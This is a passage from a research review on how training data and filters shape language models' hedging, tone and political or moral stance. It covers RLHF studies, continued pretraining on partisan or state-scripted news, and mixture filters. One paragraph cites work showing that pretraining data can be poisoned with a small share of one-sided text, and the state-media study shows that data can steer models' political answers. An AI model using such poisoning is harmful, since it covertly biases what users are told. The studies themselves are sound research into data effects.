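If the people who rate answers dislike hedges, preference tuning could remove hedging that a model learned from its corpus. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined this possibility by giving models multiple-choice questions and asking them to state how certain they were, explain their reasoning, or both. They searched the answers for 105 expressions of uncertainty and 76 of certainty. They had revised this list over six rounds of checking by hand until it was more than 90% accurate.

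In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, base models and the one model with only supervised fine-tuning used more expressions of uncertainty than of certainty. Models that had also gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model toward answers that people prefer, used more expressions of certainty. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the result may not describe current assistants.

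Zhou and colleagues also looked for the cause in the preference data. In four widely used datasets, expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% versus 2.72%). Raters seem to have mildly preferred plain statements and disliked hedges somewhat more strongly.

A reward model (a model that learns to predict people's ratings) trained on these datasets had a much larger bias than the human data. When it scored replies to questions about capital cities, plain statements averaged 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of uncertainty −1.86. The replies were only openings, such as "I think it's", and scores for such fragments may not apply to complete answers. The small differences in the human data are more reliable, and they suggest that preference tuning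 discouraged hedging, though perhaps only slightly in each comparison.

A more recent result seems to show the opposite. In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) report that base models produced significantly fewer markers of confidence or doubt than tuned models on two sets of questions, one about general facts and one about common sense. They noticed this while choosing models for another experiment, so they used only tuned ones.

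The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. *Relying on the Unreliable* compares uncertain expressions with certain ones, whereas Liu and colleagues count markers of both kinds. Suppose that in 100 answers a base model uses 7 expressions of uncertainty and 3 of certainty, while a tuned model uses 30 and 50. The tuned model uses more markers, as Liu and colleagues found, and mostly expresses certainty, as the earlier study found. It also hedges about four times as often as the base model, so neither result alone shows which kind of model hedges more.

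The prompt probably explains much of the gap in the 2025 study by Liu and colleagues. They instructed each model to give its answer first and then include exactly one marker. Base models often don't follow such instructions as tuned models do, so the count partly measures instruction-following. The counting method adds to the problem because each model had to extract the markers from its own answers, and base models may be worse at that too. GPT-4o mini handled the cases where a model's extraction failed. Liu and colleagues also describe the result as a difference in "linguistic diversity", so the figure may be the number of different markers, in which case a model that always wrote "I think" would score very low.

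Obedience is a weaker explanation for the reversal in the older study, because the balance between certain and uncertain expressions doesn't depend directly on how many a model produces. Register could still explain part of the reversal. Given a quiz question and a request to mention certainty, a base model may continue as a forum user would, and forum answers contain many hedges, while the tuned model answers as an assistant. The study may therefore be comparing two registers, and tuning may not have changed how the model would write a forum post.

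The Reddit experiment supports the idea that a prompt's register affects hedging. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva rewrote the disputes in neutral third-person language, the same assistants explained their verdicts more confidently, by 0.82 markers per 1,000 words. The explanations averaged about 90 words, so this is a small change of about one marker in every 13 explanations. Register would need to have a much larger effect to explain a complete reversal, but the multiple-choice prompts also differ from ordinary prose far more than one account of a dispute differs from another.

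Researchers could measure how much post-training changes hedging in ordinary writing by giving base and tuned versions of current models the same unfinished texts, such as the first paragraphs of an encyclopedia entry or a forum answer, and counting the hedges in the continuations. The prompts would not ask for hedges. Without such a test, there is little basis for saying how large the change is.

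### Training on hedged passages

Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, tested whether the way a text is written affects a model's moral stance when the topic stays the same. They prepared 1,000 pairs of short passages about animals, covering 100 topics such as slaughter audits and laboratory research. Both passages in a pair describe the same scene but differ in one of ten features, including hedging, certainty, moral vocabulary and emotion words. In one pair, the hedged passage reports that an animal is "possibly trapped" in a ventilation shaft, while the other states outright that it is there.

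The researchers used two base models, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion. For each feature, they fine-tuned one copy of the model on the 100 passages that had it and another on the 100 that lacked it. They repeated this with five random seeds, which made 100 training runs per model.

An earlier version of the experiment gave a false result. Brazilek and Dunn measured how well each trained model predicted other text about animal welfare, and both moral vocabulary and hedging seemed to have strong effects. But the passages with moral vocabulary also contained more words about animal welfare, such as "cruelty", where the matched passages had words such as "protocol". Training on them led the models to give higher probability to the animal welfare words, which both supporters and opponents of animal welfare use. When Brazilek and Dunn controlled for vocabulary, the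 effects disappeared.

The new test was a forced choice between two prepared answers with nearly the same vocabulary. Each of its 50 questions has one answer that favors animal welfare and one that opposes it. One question, for example, asks whether consumers should switch to cage-free eggs. Both answers call the suffering of caged hens a welfare harm, but one concludes that cage-free eggs are the right choice and the other that the costs are too high. On average, the answers in a pair shared 94% of the animal-welfare words that appeared in either. If training makes the word "suffering" more probable, the probability of both answers rises about equally, and the model's preference between them hardly changes.

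A model's score for an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is the average log-probability of its tokens,

$$s(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The model prefers the answer with the higher score. Suppose that the answer in favor of cage-free eggs has 24 tokens and a total log-probability of −52.8, while the answer against has 26 tokens and a total of −54.6. The first answer has the higher total, partly because it is shorter. The averages are −2.20 and −2.10, so after normalization the model prefers the second answer. The model scores each answer separately and sees no letters, which also rules out answer-order bias.

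In both models, training on hedged passages produced a significantly weaker preference for the pro-welfare answers than training on unhedged ones. Concrete sensory description had the same effect. Moral vocabulary, narrative structure, severe harm and events set in the present strengthened the preference in both models. Certainty, emotion words and evaluative language strengthened it significantly only in Llama. Switching between first and third person made no significant difference in either model.

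Each comparison is between two fine-tuned models, and the base models already favored animal welfare. One preferred the pro-welfare answer on 96% of the questions before any fine-tuning. Most of the fine-tuning weakened Llama's original preference, even when the passages had a feature that helped, and only three features raised it above its starting point. Brazilek and Dunn therefore interpret the results mainly as differences in how well a stance survives further training. They suggest that training on such a narrow set of passages weakens something the model had learned from much more varied text.

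Two of the ten features, certainty and hedging, can be used to check each other. The passages without certainty contain phrases like "suggests the possible presence", so the certainty pairs and the hedging pairs test nearly the same contrast. In Llama the results agree. In Mistral they point in the same direction, but only the hedging result is significant. The effect of hedging therefore looks real but sensitive to the particular passages. The five random seeds can't measure that sensitivity, because every run for a given feature used the same 100 pairs.

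Even when their vocabulary is matched, the answers also differ in sentence structure. Brazilek and Dunn note that the pro-welfare answers tend to be direct statements, while the opposing answers more often concede a point before rejecting it. Hedged passages have a structure similar to that of the opposing answers. In the one about the ventilation shaft, an animal may be trapped, "though" the sensors could be detecting something else. Training on such passages might make a model assign higher probability to qualified sentences, and therefore to the opposing answers, without changing its view of animals. The pro-welfare answers also contain more intensifiers, such as "highly sentient" and "severe" harm, which could favor models trained on emotional or emphatic text.

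They suggest balancing sentence structure in future versions. Half of the pro-welfare answers could concede a point first, and half of the opposing answers could be direct. If training on hedges still weakened the preference, style would be a much less likely explanation. That result would also be surprising, because many of the hedges concern facts, such as whether an animal is in the shaft, and a model would have to extend that caution to moral questions.

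The experiment is also very small compared with pretraining. Each training set has about 14,000 characters, or a few pages of text, all of it about animals. Brazilek and Dunn trained with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. The effects of certainty, emotion words and evaluative language shrank considerably in the larger model, perhaps because 100 passages are barely enough to change it. It is unknown whether hedged text has the same effect when it makes up a small part of a varied corpus of trillions of tokens. The test also doesn't measure whether training on hedges makes a model hedge more in its own writing.

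Brazilek and Dunn had first tried a technique called MAGIC, which estimates how each training document affects a model's output. As they increased the data from 100 to 1,000 pairs, the estimated effects shrank toward zero, and the largest ones changed direction between versions of the dataset. MAGIC had worked in earlier research comparing Wikipedia edits about animal welfare with Wikipedia text on unrelated topics. Two passages that differ only in a hedge change a model in almost the same way, so the effect of the hedge is hard to distinguish from random variation in training. Tracing a model's tone to particular pretraining documents is likely to be much harder than tracing its knowledge of a topic.

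## Whether adding opinionated text changes a model's stance

Brazilek and Dunn used only a few pages of text to compare hedged and assertive descriptions of the same scenes. Other researchers have trained models on much more text, chosen because it favors one side. They mostly use continued pretraining, which means training a finished model further to predict text. If the model's stance moves toward the side the text favors, the text probably caused the change. The correlations between corpora and models can't establish this, because no experimenter chose which corpus each model was trained on.

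### Partisan news and Reddit posts

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They assembled six corpora of about the same size. Three contained news articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, and three contained Reddit posts from left-leaning, right-leaning and non-political communities. They used a classifier to remove hateful text, then trained copies of RoBERTa and GPT-2 on each corpus. Both models date from 2019, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. RoBERTa also isn't strictly a base model, since it learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides.

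The researchers measured the effect with the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test. A higher score means more conservative on the social axis and more right-wing on the economic one. They gave RoBERTa each statement followed by "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "support" with those of words like "disagree" and "refute". GPT-2 wrote replies to the statements, and a separate model classified each reply as agreeing or disagreeing.

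Training on left- or right-leaning text generally moved the models' political stance in the same direction. Left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03 on a scale from −10 to 10, but the average changes for RoBERTa were much smaller.

| Axis | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Social | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| Economic | 0.61 | 0.90 |

Feng and colleagues suggest that Reddit affected social scores more because people there argue mostly about social controversies, while news outlets cover the economy more. If so, a source changes a model's stance mainly on the issues that source covers.

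The average change of 1.60 for the three Reddit corpora is hard to reconcile with the largest shift, a change of 6.00 from one of them. Even if the other two had no effect, the average size of the three changes would be at least 2.00. Shifts in opposite directions may partly cancel in the 1.60 average, in which case the individual corpora moved RoBERTa further than the table suggests.

Feng and colleagues described most of the shifts as relatively small and concluded that a pretrained model's existing lean is hard to change. They thought the partisan corpora might be too small, or the extra training too short, to have more effect, so they trained RoBERTa on more partisan text and for more passes. Its economic scores stayed near the center, and its social scores changed but did not come close to either extreme.

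This could mean that the effects of the original pretraining are very hard to change, but it could also be a result of the test. A model that misunderstands many of the statements will give inconsistent answers, which pull its score toward the center, as they did for the base models in Rozado's tests. Training it on more partisan text wouldn't necessarily help it understand the statements.

The retrained models also differed, beyond their questionnaire answers, when Feng and colleagues turned them into hate speech detectors. The detector built on left-leaning Reddit posts scored 89.8 on hate speech against Black people and 85.1 on hate speech against white people, compared with 88.0 and 86.9 for the detector built on right-leaning posts. The gaps are under two points, but they go in opposite directions, so they can't come simply from one corpus producing a worse model.

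The experiment's main weakness is that the corpora differ in topic as well as slant. This is clearest for Reddit, where the centrist corpus isn't about politics. The left- and right-leaning corpora are a better comparison, but left-leaning communities may discuss different issues from right-leaning ones. To isolate the effect of slant, researchers need sets of text that differ in slant but cover the same subjects.

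### News scripted by the Chinese government

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains six studies of how state control of the media affects language models. The third is a continued pretraining experiment with texts matched by topic. It used the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a base model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese in pretraining and so had probably seen almost no Chinese state media.

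They trained three copies of the model, each on a different set of Chinese documents.

| Training set | Contents | Matched to scripted news on |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted news | Newspaper articles that follow a government script | |
| Other news | Unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers | Topic, year and length |
| Web text | Random pages from CulturaX, a cleaned web corpus | Length |

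Both news sets came from a sample of about a million articles that 46 official and commercial newspapers published between 2012 and 2022. Members of the team had earlier estimated that the propaganda authorities planted 5.6% of these articles. The web text excluded pages that shared much of their wording with state-coordinated media.

To match the two news sets, Waight and colleagues used a topic model, which finds groups of words that often occur together and estimates how much of each article belongs to each group. They merged its 110 topics into broader categories, such as local politics or business and finance, and recorded which categories made up more than 20% of an article. They then paired each scripted article with an unscripted one that had the same categories, year and approximate length. About one scripted article in eight had no match, which left 41,517 articles in each set.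 They also arranged both sets in the same sequence of topics, years and lengths, because text seen later in training can have more influence.

Like Brazilek and Dunn, they trained with LoRA. Training ran for 1,000 steps of 64 examples, each up to 512 tokens long. They saved a copy of each model every 100 steps, then taught all the copies and the original Llama 2 to answer questions by fine-tuning them on the same 6,706 instructions, which were mostly in English.

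The researchers then asked each model 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. For each question, GPT-4o compared the retrained model's answer with the original model's and chose the one more favorable to China. The score is the share of questions on which GPT-4o chose the retrained model's answer, so 50% means no overall difference.

After being retrained on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the more favorable answer almost 80% of the time. Those examples contained at most 3.3 million tokens, a tiny amount compared with pretraining. All three training sets made the answers more favorable, and scripted news had the largest effect.

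The answers to "Is China an autocracy?" illustrate the difference. The original model and the one retrained on web text both said yes. The model retrained on other news said no and described the political system as a hybrid, while the one retrained on scripted news called China a democracy. All three retrained models had completed all 1,000 steps.

Another question was whether Chinese local elections are fair. The original model answered that they were "to a certain extent", and the model trained on scripted news answered yes without reservation. The model trained on other news also answered yes, but then listed several unfair rules. The model trained on web text answered yes too, and wrongly described China's electoral system as multi-party. So a favorable answer can come from a factual error, even when the added text contains no propaganda.

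With 144 questions, a result of 80% has a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points. That margin leaves out variation between training runs, and the ten saved copies for each set come from the same run. But the results were similar when Waight and colleagues changed a LoRA setting and when they repeated the experiment with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The score measures only how often an answer was more favorable, not by how much. When GPT-4o instead judged each answer separately, scripted news still had the largest effect.

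The effect of training on scripted news depended heavily on the language of the question. It was weaker in English than in simplified Chinese. Among the other languages, it was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, whose writing shares tokens with simplified Chinese. Fine-tuning on a Chinese translation of the instructions weakened the effect. These results suggest that a model doesn't hold a single opinion of the Chinese government across languages. A question in Chinese may partly cue the model to continue in the style of the Chinese text it has just trained on.

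### What the matched news controls for

The figure of 80% says little by itself about the effect of propaganda. Llama 2 had seen so little Chinese that any Chinese text could have changed its answers, for example by improving its grasp of the questions. Chinese web pages may also be more favorable to China on average than English ones, even when the government has no hand in them. The two comparison sets help separate these effects. If $F$ is the average favorability of a model's answers, then

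$$F_{\text{scripted}}-F_{\text{original}}=(F_{\text{web}}-F_{\text{original}})+(F_{\text{news}}-F_{\text{web}})+(F_{\text{scripted}}-F_{\text{news}}).$$

The web term is the effect of training on general Chinese text. The news term is the further effect of replacing that text with state-controlled news. The argument about propaganda depends on the remaining term, the effect of scripting. The two news sets share a language and general register, and they match in year, length and broad topic. The models also had the same amount of training and the same instructions afterward, so none of these factors can easily explain the difference.

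But two articles in the same category can still cover very different topics. A scripted article about a Party congress and an unscripted one about a city council could both count as politics. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that the categories are broad and that some differences in topic remain.

In another study by the same researchers, state-coordinated wording appeared in 1.64% of CulturaX's Chinese documents, but in 3% to 24% of those that mentioned political leaders and institutions. Scripted articles therefore probably discuss these subjects more often than other news does. The 144 test questions are about the same subjects, so scripted news could have had more effect partly because it contained more relevant text.

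Articles that follow government scripts may also repeat the same phrases more often, even though the researchers removed duplicates. A model may learn a claim more easily from a hundred articles with nearly identical wording than from a hundred that express it differently. In that case, some of the effect would come from the uniform wording, and equally favorable articles with more varied wording would change the model less.

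In another respect, the comparison probably understates the influence of state media. The unscripted articles also come from state-controlled newspapers and may present the government favorably. The difference between the two news sets measures only the added effect of scripting, so it leaves out any effect the sets share.

Waight and colleagues matched topics but did not include critical Chinese articles on them. If such articles had made the answers less favorable, that would be strong evidence that a model moves toward whichever side its new text takes. Feng and colleagues trained models on text from both sides but did not match topics.

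### Two encyclopedias with the same articles

*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) is a newer study that uses much more closely matched texts, 52,304 political articles that exist in both Wikipedia and Grokipedia, xAI's machine-written encyclopedia. At each of two model sizes, the researchers trained one copy of Qwen3 on the Wikipedia versions and another on the Grokipedia versions. They started from Qwen3 models that were already assistants and did no further post-training.

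The experiment measured receptiveness to other people's arguments, which is related to stance but distinct from it. Each model debated statements from the Political Compass Test with simulated users over five turns. The users argued from either left-wing or right-wing values, but both kinds defended both sides of every statement. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user because it gives the state too much power. Other language models judged whether Qwen3 had accepted the user's argument by the end of the debate.

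The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often Qwen3 accepted arguments from left-wing users than from right-wing users, after adjusting for other differences between the debates.

| Model | No added training | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 16.2 | 13.1 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 14.3 | 8.6 | 0.1 |

Training on Grokipedia removed left-wing users' advantage. Elbouanani and colleagues describe the smaller model's result, −1.2, as a reversal, but it is not significantly different from zero.

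As in the Chinese experiment, the original model is a misleading baseline, because training on Wikipedia also reduced the gap, by 3.1 points in the smaller model and 5.7 in the larger one. For the larger model, that is 40% of the reduction produced by Grokipedia, so some of the change may come from training on any set of political articles. The differences between the two trained copies, 14.4 points for the smaller model and 8.5 for the larger one, are better estimates of the effect of choosing one encyclopedia over the other.

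Even with the same list of articles, the encyclopedias differ in more than their politics. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) describes earlier comparisons, which found that Grokipedia's articles are much longer and have poorer citations. Both encyclopedias mostly framed politics in a left-leaning way, with Grokipedia modestly to the right of Wikipedia. It is surprising that such a modest difference in slant would remove the whole gap. The experiment can't rule out that Grokipedia's machine-written style contributed.

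The gap can also mislead, because a model that rejects every argument, or accepts every one, treats left- and right-wing users equally. The 95% interval for the larger model after Grokipedia training runs from −0.9 to 1.2 points, about half as wide as after Wikipedia training. An interval this narrow could mean that the model was accepting almost none of the arguments, or nearly all of them. The overall acceptance rates for each trained copy would show whether the model had become more even-handed or just less responsive to its users.

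The experiment extends the earlier evidence to newer models and to sources that differ only modestly in slant, and its outcome measure doesn't depend on multiple-choice answers. But the researchers used the same random seed for every run, so their uncertainty estimates don't include how much the results would vary if they trained the models again.

### Continued pretraining and a changed mixture

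These experiments train a finished model on new text, so they test the effect of a data mixture only indirectly. The most direct test is a mixture ablation, which trains otherwise identical models from the start on different mixtures. Waight and colleagues considered that too expensive and call their method "an imperfect approximation" of it. They present the result as evidence of a plausible mechanism and say they don't know how closely their method resembles the training of commercial models.

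Their main concern is the order of training. A model's parameters keep changing as it learns, so later text can overwrite some of what it learned from earlier text, which is called catastrophic forgetting. In the experiment, the Chinese articles came after all of Llama 2's pretraining, and only the instructions followed them. In an ordinary pretraining run, the same articles would be scattered through the corpus, and the model would then train on a lot of other text. Continued pretraining therefore probably exaggerates their influence.

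The new text is also far more concentrated than it would be in a normal mixture. In the experiment, all 64 examples in each batch were scripted news. If 1.64% of the documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX match state-coordinated media, a batch of 64 would contain about one of them, and the other 63 may push the model in different directions. The share can be much higher in languages with little text online. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media makes up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur, which is still far below the experiment's 100%.

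Researchers can make continued pretraining more like a mixture by varying the share of slanted text. *Layer of Truth* (2025) uses this approach to study factual beliefs. The added text gives either a true or a false version of each fact, and the false versions make up between 10% and 100% of the text. A similar experiment on stance could use arguments for and against a policy. It would show whether a model's stance changes gradually with the balance of the text or stays almost the same until one side dominates.

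A finished model may also respond to training text differently from one that is still learning the basics of language. It already associates certain arguments with certain kinds of writers, so a small amount of partisan text might be enough to make it more likely to write like one of them. But its existing stance may be hard to change, as Feng and colleagues suspected. LoRA may also limit the change, because it leaves the original parameters fixed. It is therefore hard to say whether starting from a finished model makes the measured effect too large or too small.

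In a pretraining mixture, a larger share of partisan news means a smaller share of something else. Continued pretraining also doesn't reproduce this trade-off, because the model has already learned from its original sources and the researchers only add to them.

There is some evidence that slanted text can also have an effect when it is part of the original mixture, not just when it comes last or is added to a finished model. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained small models from scratch and found that a tiny share of text favoring one company over another shifted the base models toward that company. But a preference between two companies is much narrower than a political stance, and most corpora contain far more competing text about migration or welfare than about a pair of companies.

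Evidence from commercial models is less direct. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 political questions about China in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants, who didn't know which answer came from which language, judged the answer to the Chinese question more favorable 75.3% of the time on average. Chinese state media in the training data could explain this result, but so could other Chinese text, and an audit of a finished commercial model has no control like the matched news articles to rule that out.

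Continued pretraining resembles midtraining more closely than main pretraining, because midtraining also comes late and uses selected text. Midtraining is so much shorter than pretraining that a source can make up a large share of it but very little of the whole corpus. Adding one-sided political articles during midtraining would therefore come much closer to the conditions of these experiments than adding them to the main pretraining corpus. The match still isn't exact, because the articles would be mixed with mathematics, code and other text.

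## Whether encyclopedic and educational upweighting changes dispositions

Developers often repeat Wikipedia in the training data, discard product pages, or filter for the web pages most like a textbook, and they judge the result by benchmark scores. These choices could also affect dispositions, because people write explainers differently from forum arguments, and the writers are often different people.

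No published mixture ablation seems to have compared how often base models hedge, or which side they take, after training on filtered versus unfiltered text. The closest experiments measured toxic output or benchmark accuracy, or used training text from another century.

### How the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu filters work

Li and colleagues built DCLM-Baseline by filtering a web crawl with a small text classifier. After removing duplicates and obvious junk from the crawl, they trained the classifier on about 400,000 documents, half of them ordinary web pages and half examples of the text they wanted. The examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of mostly machine-written instructions and answers, and from popular answers on Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations. The classifier learned to tell the two halves apart by their words and word pairs. They then used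 it to score every remaining page in the crawl and kept the top 10%.

This procedure scores a page highly if its wording resembles that of a helpful answer. It doesn't check whether the page is true, fair or polite. Li and colleagues chose these examples because the resulting models did best on benchmarks. When they instead used the kind of text OpenAI had treated as good for GPT-3 (encyclopedia articles, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to), the score on their main set of tests was 3.5 points lower.

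The FineWeb-Edu filter relies on ratings instead of examples. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 rate about 460,000 web pages for educational value, from 0 to 5. A page earned a point for having some basic information on an educational topic, and further points for being coherent, relevant to a school curriculum and suitable for teaching children. They aimed at school level because the ratings would otherwise have favored very technical pages. They then trained a much smaller model to predict Llama's ratings, ran it over all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, their general web corpus, and kept the pages that scored at least 3. This left about 1.3 trillion tokens, or 9%. Training on these pages instead of all of FineWeb raised accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 33% to 37%.

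Neither filter uses register labels, but the way each was built suggests which registers it favors. The DCLM filter should favor answers, how-to guides and casual explanations addressed to a reader, while the FineWeb-Edu filter should favor lessons and reference pages. If so, they could move tone in opposite directions, since answers addressed to a reader contain many more second-person pronouns than reference pages do. A filter that selects answers might also make a model hedge more, because answers on Stack Exchange contain about twice as many hedges as questions do. The DCLM filter also favors pages that resemble the output of finished assistants, because so many of its training examples came from them.

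### What a filter does to shares of registers and opinions

A filter upweights one register by discarding more of the others. If register $i$ has share $w_i$ and the filter keeps a fraction $k_i$ of it, the new share is

$$w_i'=\frac{w_i k_i}{\sum_j w_j k_j}.$$

In the web corpus in *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025), informational pages make up about 24% of the tokens across the nine main registers, opinion 15% and forum discussion 11%. Starting from these shares, a filter that keeps 20% of informational and how-to pages and 5% of everything else would raise informational pages to 53% of the corpus and lower opinion to 8% and discussion to 6%. These filter rates are hypothetical, but filters that discard nine tenths of the web could easily cause changes of this size.

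A smaller share of opinion doesn't by itself change the balance of opinion. If the filter keeps a fraction $k_S$ of the documents that support a policy and $k_O$ of those that oppose it, the corpus's stance score becomes

$$\frac{k_S S-k_O O}{k_S S+k_O O}.$$

OLMo 2's pretraining sample scored 0.53 on support for a larger welfare state. Keeping 10% of the documents on each side leaves that score unchanged. Keeping 10% of the supporting documents and 5% of the opposing ones raises it to 0.73, even though the corpus then contains far less political text.

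Real filters may well treat the two sides differently, because they can favor some groups of writers over others. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the GPT-3 filter and ran it on US high school newspapers. It gave higher scores to papers from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Location and education are both related to how people vote, so such a filter could change the balance of opinion without referring to politics. Ceron and colleagues' more curated corpora leaned the same way as their others but to a different degree, which hints at this effect. However, the corpora also had different sources and dates, so the filters may not be responsible.

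### Toxic output after filtering

Toxicity seems to be the only aspect of tone that researchers have measured under different quality filters. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2024), in *Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, varying the age of the text, its sources, and the strength of quality and toxicity filters. Their quality filter favored pages that resembled Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites, so it comes close to encyclopedic upweighting. Stronger quality filtering raised benchmark scores but made the models produce more toxic text. Removing toxic pages reduced both toxic output and benchmark scores.

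This result is probably the best evidence that an ordinary filter can change how a base model sounds, though many people would have expected the opposite effect. Books may explain part of it, because a well-written novel can contain many insults. Longpre and colleagues also found that the characteristics of the text sources did not predict a filter's effects, which is a good reason not to rely on register shares alone to calculate them.

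The models are small and quite old, so the direction of the result matters more than its size. Toxicity is also a rough measure of tone. Automatic scores respond to slurs, threats and insults, so a model could become much more or much less tentative without changing its score.

Microsoft's report on phi-1.5, *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), seems to point the other way. The 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained mainly on machine-written text in the style of textbooks. The researchers wrote 86 prompts meant to provoke toxic or biased replies and graded the replies by hand. phi-1.5 failed on 34 of them, while the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Falcon failed on 54 and 50. The larger models also gave more replies that showed no understanding of the prompt. Excluding those replies, phi-1.5's failure rate was about 42%, and each of the others' was more than 70%.

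The phi-1.5 report attributes the improvement to the absence of web data, but the machine-written textbooks may also have played a part. A model that writes textbooks on request has usually been through post-training, and its politeness may carry over into the text. phi-1.5 also differs from Llama 2 and Falcon in size and length of training, and the researchers graded their own model. Training a version of phi-1.5 on real textbooks would help separate the effect of an educational register from that of a polite assistant's manner. The two results are compatible, because Longpre and colleagues selected pages that people had written, while Microsoft replaced such pages with machine-written text.

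### Models trained on a single register

Myntti and colleagues ran the best-controlled comparison of registers, or kinds of web page. They trained models of 1.71 billion parameters for 100 billion tokens each, with the same design and settings, and varied only the register of the pages, which a classifier had labeled. They used a deduplicated version of the corpus with little further cleaning, since cleaning might have affected some registers more than others.

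The table gives each model's average accuracy at the end of training across nine benchmarks, which cover science questions, everyday reasoning and general knowledge.

| Training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pages that both instruct and inform | 46.5% |
| Unfiltered mix of all registers | 45.7% |
| Descriptions of a thing or person | 45.2% |
| Opinion | 44.7% |
| How-to and instructions | 44.7% |
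| Narrative (news and blogs) | 44.1% |
| Informational pages, including wikis | 43.7% |
| Forum discussion | 43.1% |
| Interviews and speeches | 42.2% |
| News alone | 41.8% |
| Advertising and commercial pages | 39.3% |
| Machine-translated text | 37.4% |
| Lyrics and poems | 35.8% |

The model trained on opinion pages, which include reviews, opinion blogs and sermons, did surprisingly well, particularly on questions about social situations and common sense. The model trained on news did surprisingly badly. A mix of instructive, how-to and descriptive pages scored 46.6%, the same as a model trained on FineWeb, and adding opinion as a fourth equal part raised the score to 47.5%. Adding narrative lowered it slightly, and adding forum discussion as well brought it down to 46.4%.

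These tests measure accuracy, not tone or stance, but the results show how a developer's choice of benchmarks could determine how much opinion and argument a model is trained on. Tuning for common-sense reasoning would add reviews and columns, while tuning for academic knowledge would probably add reference pages. The informational model is only in the middle of the table, but it has the highest score of all 19 models in the study if each of MMLU's 57 subjects counts as a separate test. Myntti and colleagues trained only one model per mixture, so differences of less than a percentage point may be due to chance.

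These models would be very useful for studying dispositions. Their unprompted text would mostly reflect the register they trained on, so researchers could give every model the same first lines of a forum thread and look for shifts within that register. Even then, a model that has never seen a forum may fail only because it doesn't know how people write there. The combination models are closer to the choices developers actually make, because each adds one register to the previous model's mixture.

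Researchers could also test the effect of the FineWeb-Edu filter without training anything. Hugging Face, the company behind FineWeb, has released small models trained in the same way on FineWeb, FineWeb-Edu and several other public corpora. Researchers could count hedges in these models' continuations of the same texts using little compute, although models this small may be too weak for questions about policy.

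### Models trained only on old text

Old and new text differ far more than educational pages differ from the rest of the web, so training a model only on text from before a certain date changes the data much more than any quality filter does. If that left the model's moral stance unchanged, filters would probably not change it either. A large change, however, would not show that filters also have an effect.

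Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. They also trained a modern twin with the same design and amount of computation, using the same amount of text from FineWeb. The twin is meant for controlled comparisons, according to its model card (talkie-lm, *talkie-web-13b-base*). The two models performed similarly on language understanding and arithmetic. Talkie did worse on knowledge questions, but removing those that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

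Levine and colleagues warn that talkie reflects the values of its training text and can produce offensive output, but they report no moral or political test of the pair, and nobody else seems to have published one. Both base models are public, and they could be tested with a forced choice between matched answers, which would need no further training.

The twins' training data differs in genre as well as age. The old corpus consists of books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions, whereas FineWeb consists of web pages. Almost everything in the old corpus went through an editor or a printer, and it contains nothing like a comment thread. If talkie hedged less than its twin, the reason could be that people in 1930 wrote more confidently, or that books and patents contain fewer hedges than web pages in any period. Modern books, newspapers and court decisions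 would be a better comparison than FineWeb for telling these explanations apart.

The old text also contains many errors because software read it from scans of printed pages. In a controlled experiment, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on text read this way learned 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. If talkie shows a weak stance, the cause could therefore be inconsistent answers due to scanning errors rather than the opinions of 1930. Adding artificial scanning errors to the modern corpus would be one way to check.

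Some later text also got into talkie's training data. A smaller, earlier version could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws, and the current one can give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such leaks would make the twins look more alike than they should.

The wording of a test can also favor one twin. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) used a modern assistant to rewrite everyday multiple-choice items in 1800s prose, so that baking cookies might become baking biscuits at the hearth. Qwen3's 4-billion-parameter base model fell from 66% to 54% accuracy, while two models trained on old text gained about four points each and talkie's score hardly changed. A moral question in modern English could similarly be harder for an old-text model to follow, so researchers should ask each question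 in both styles before treating a difference in answers as a difference in values.

### Talkie and GPT-5.5 on moral questions

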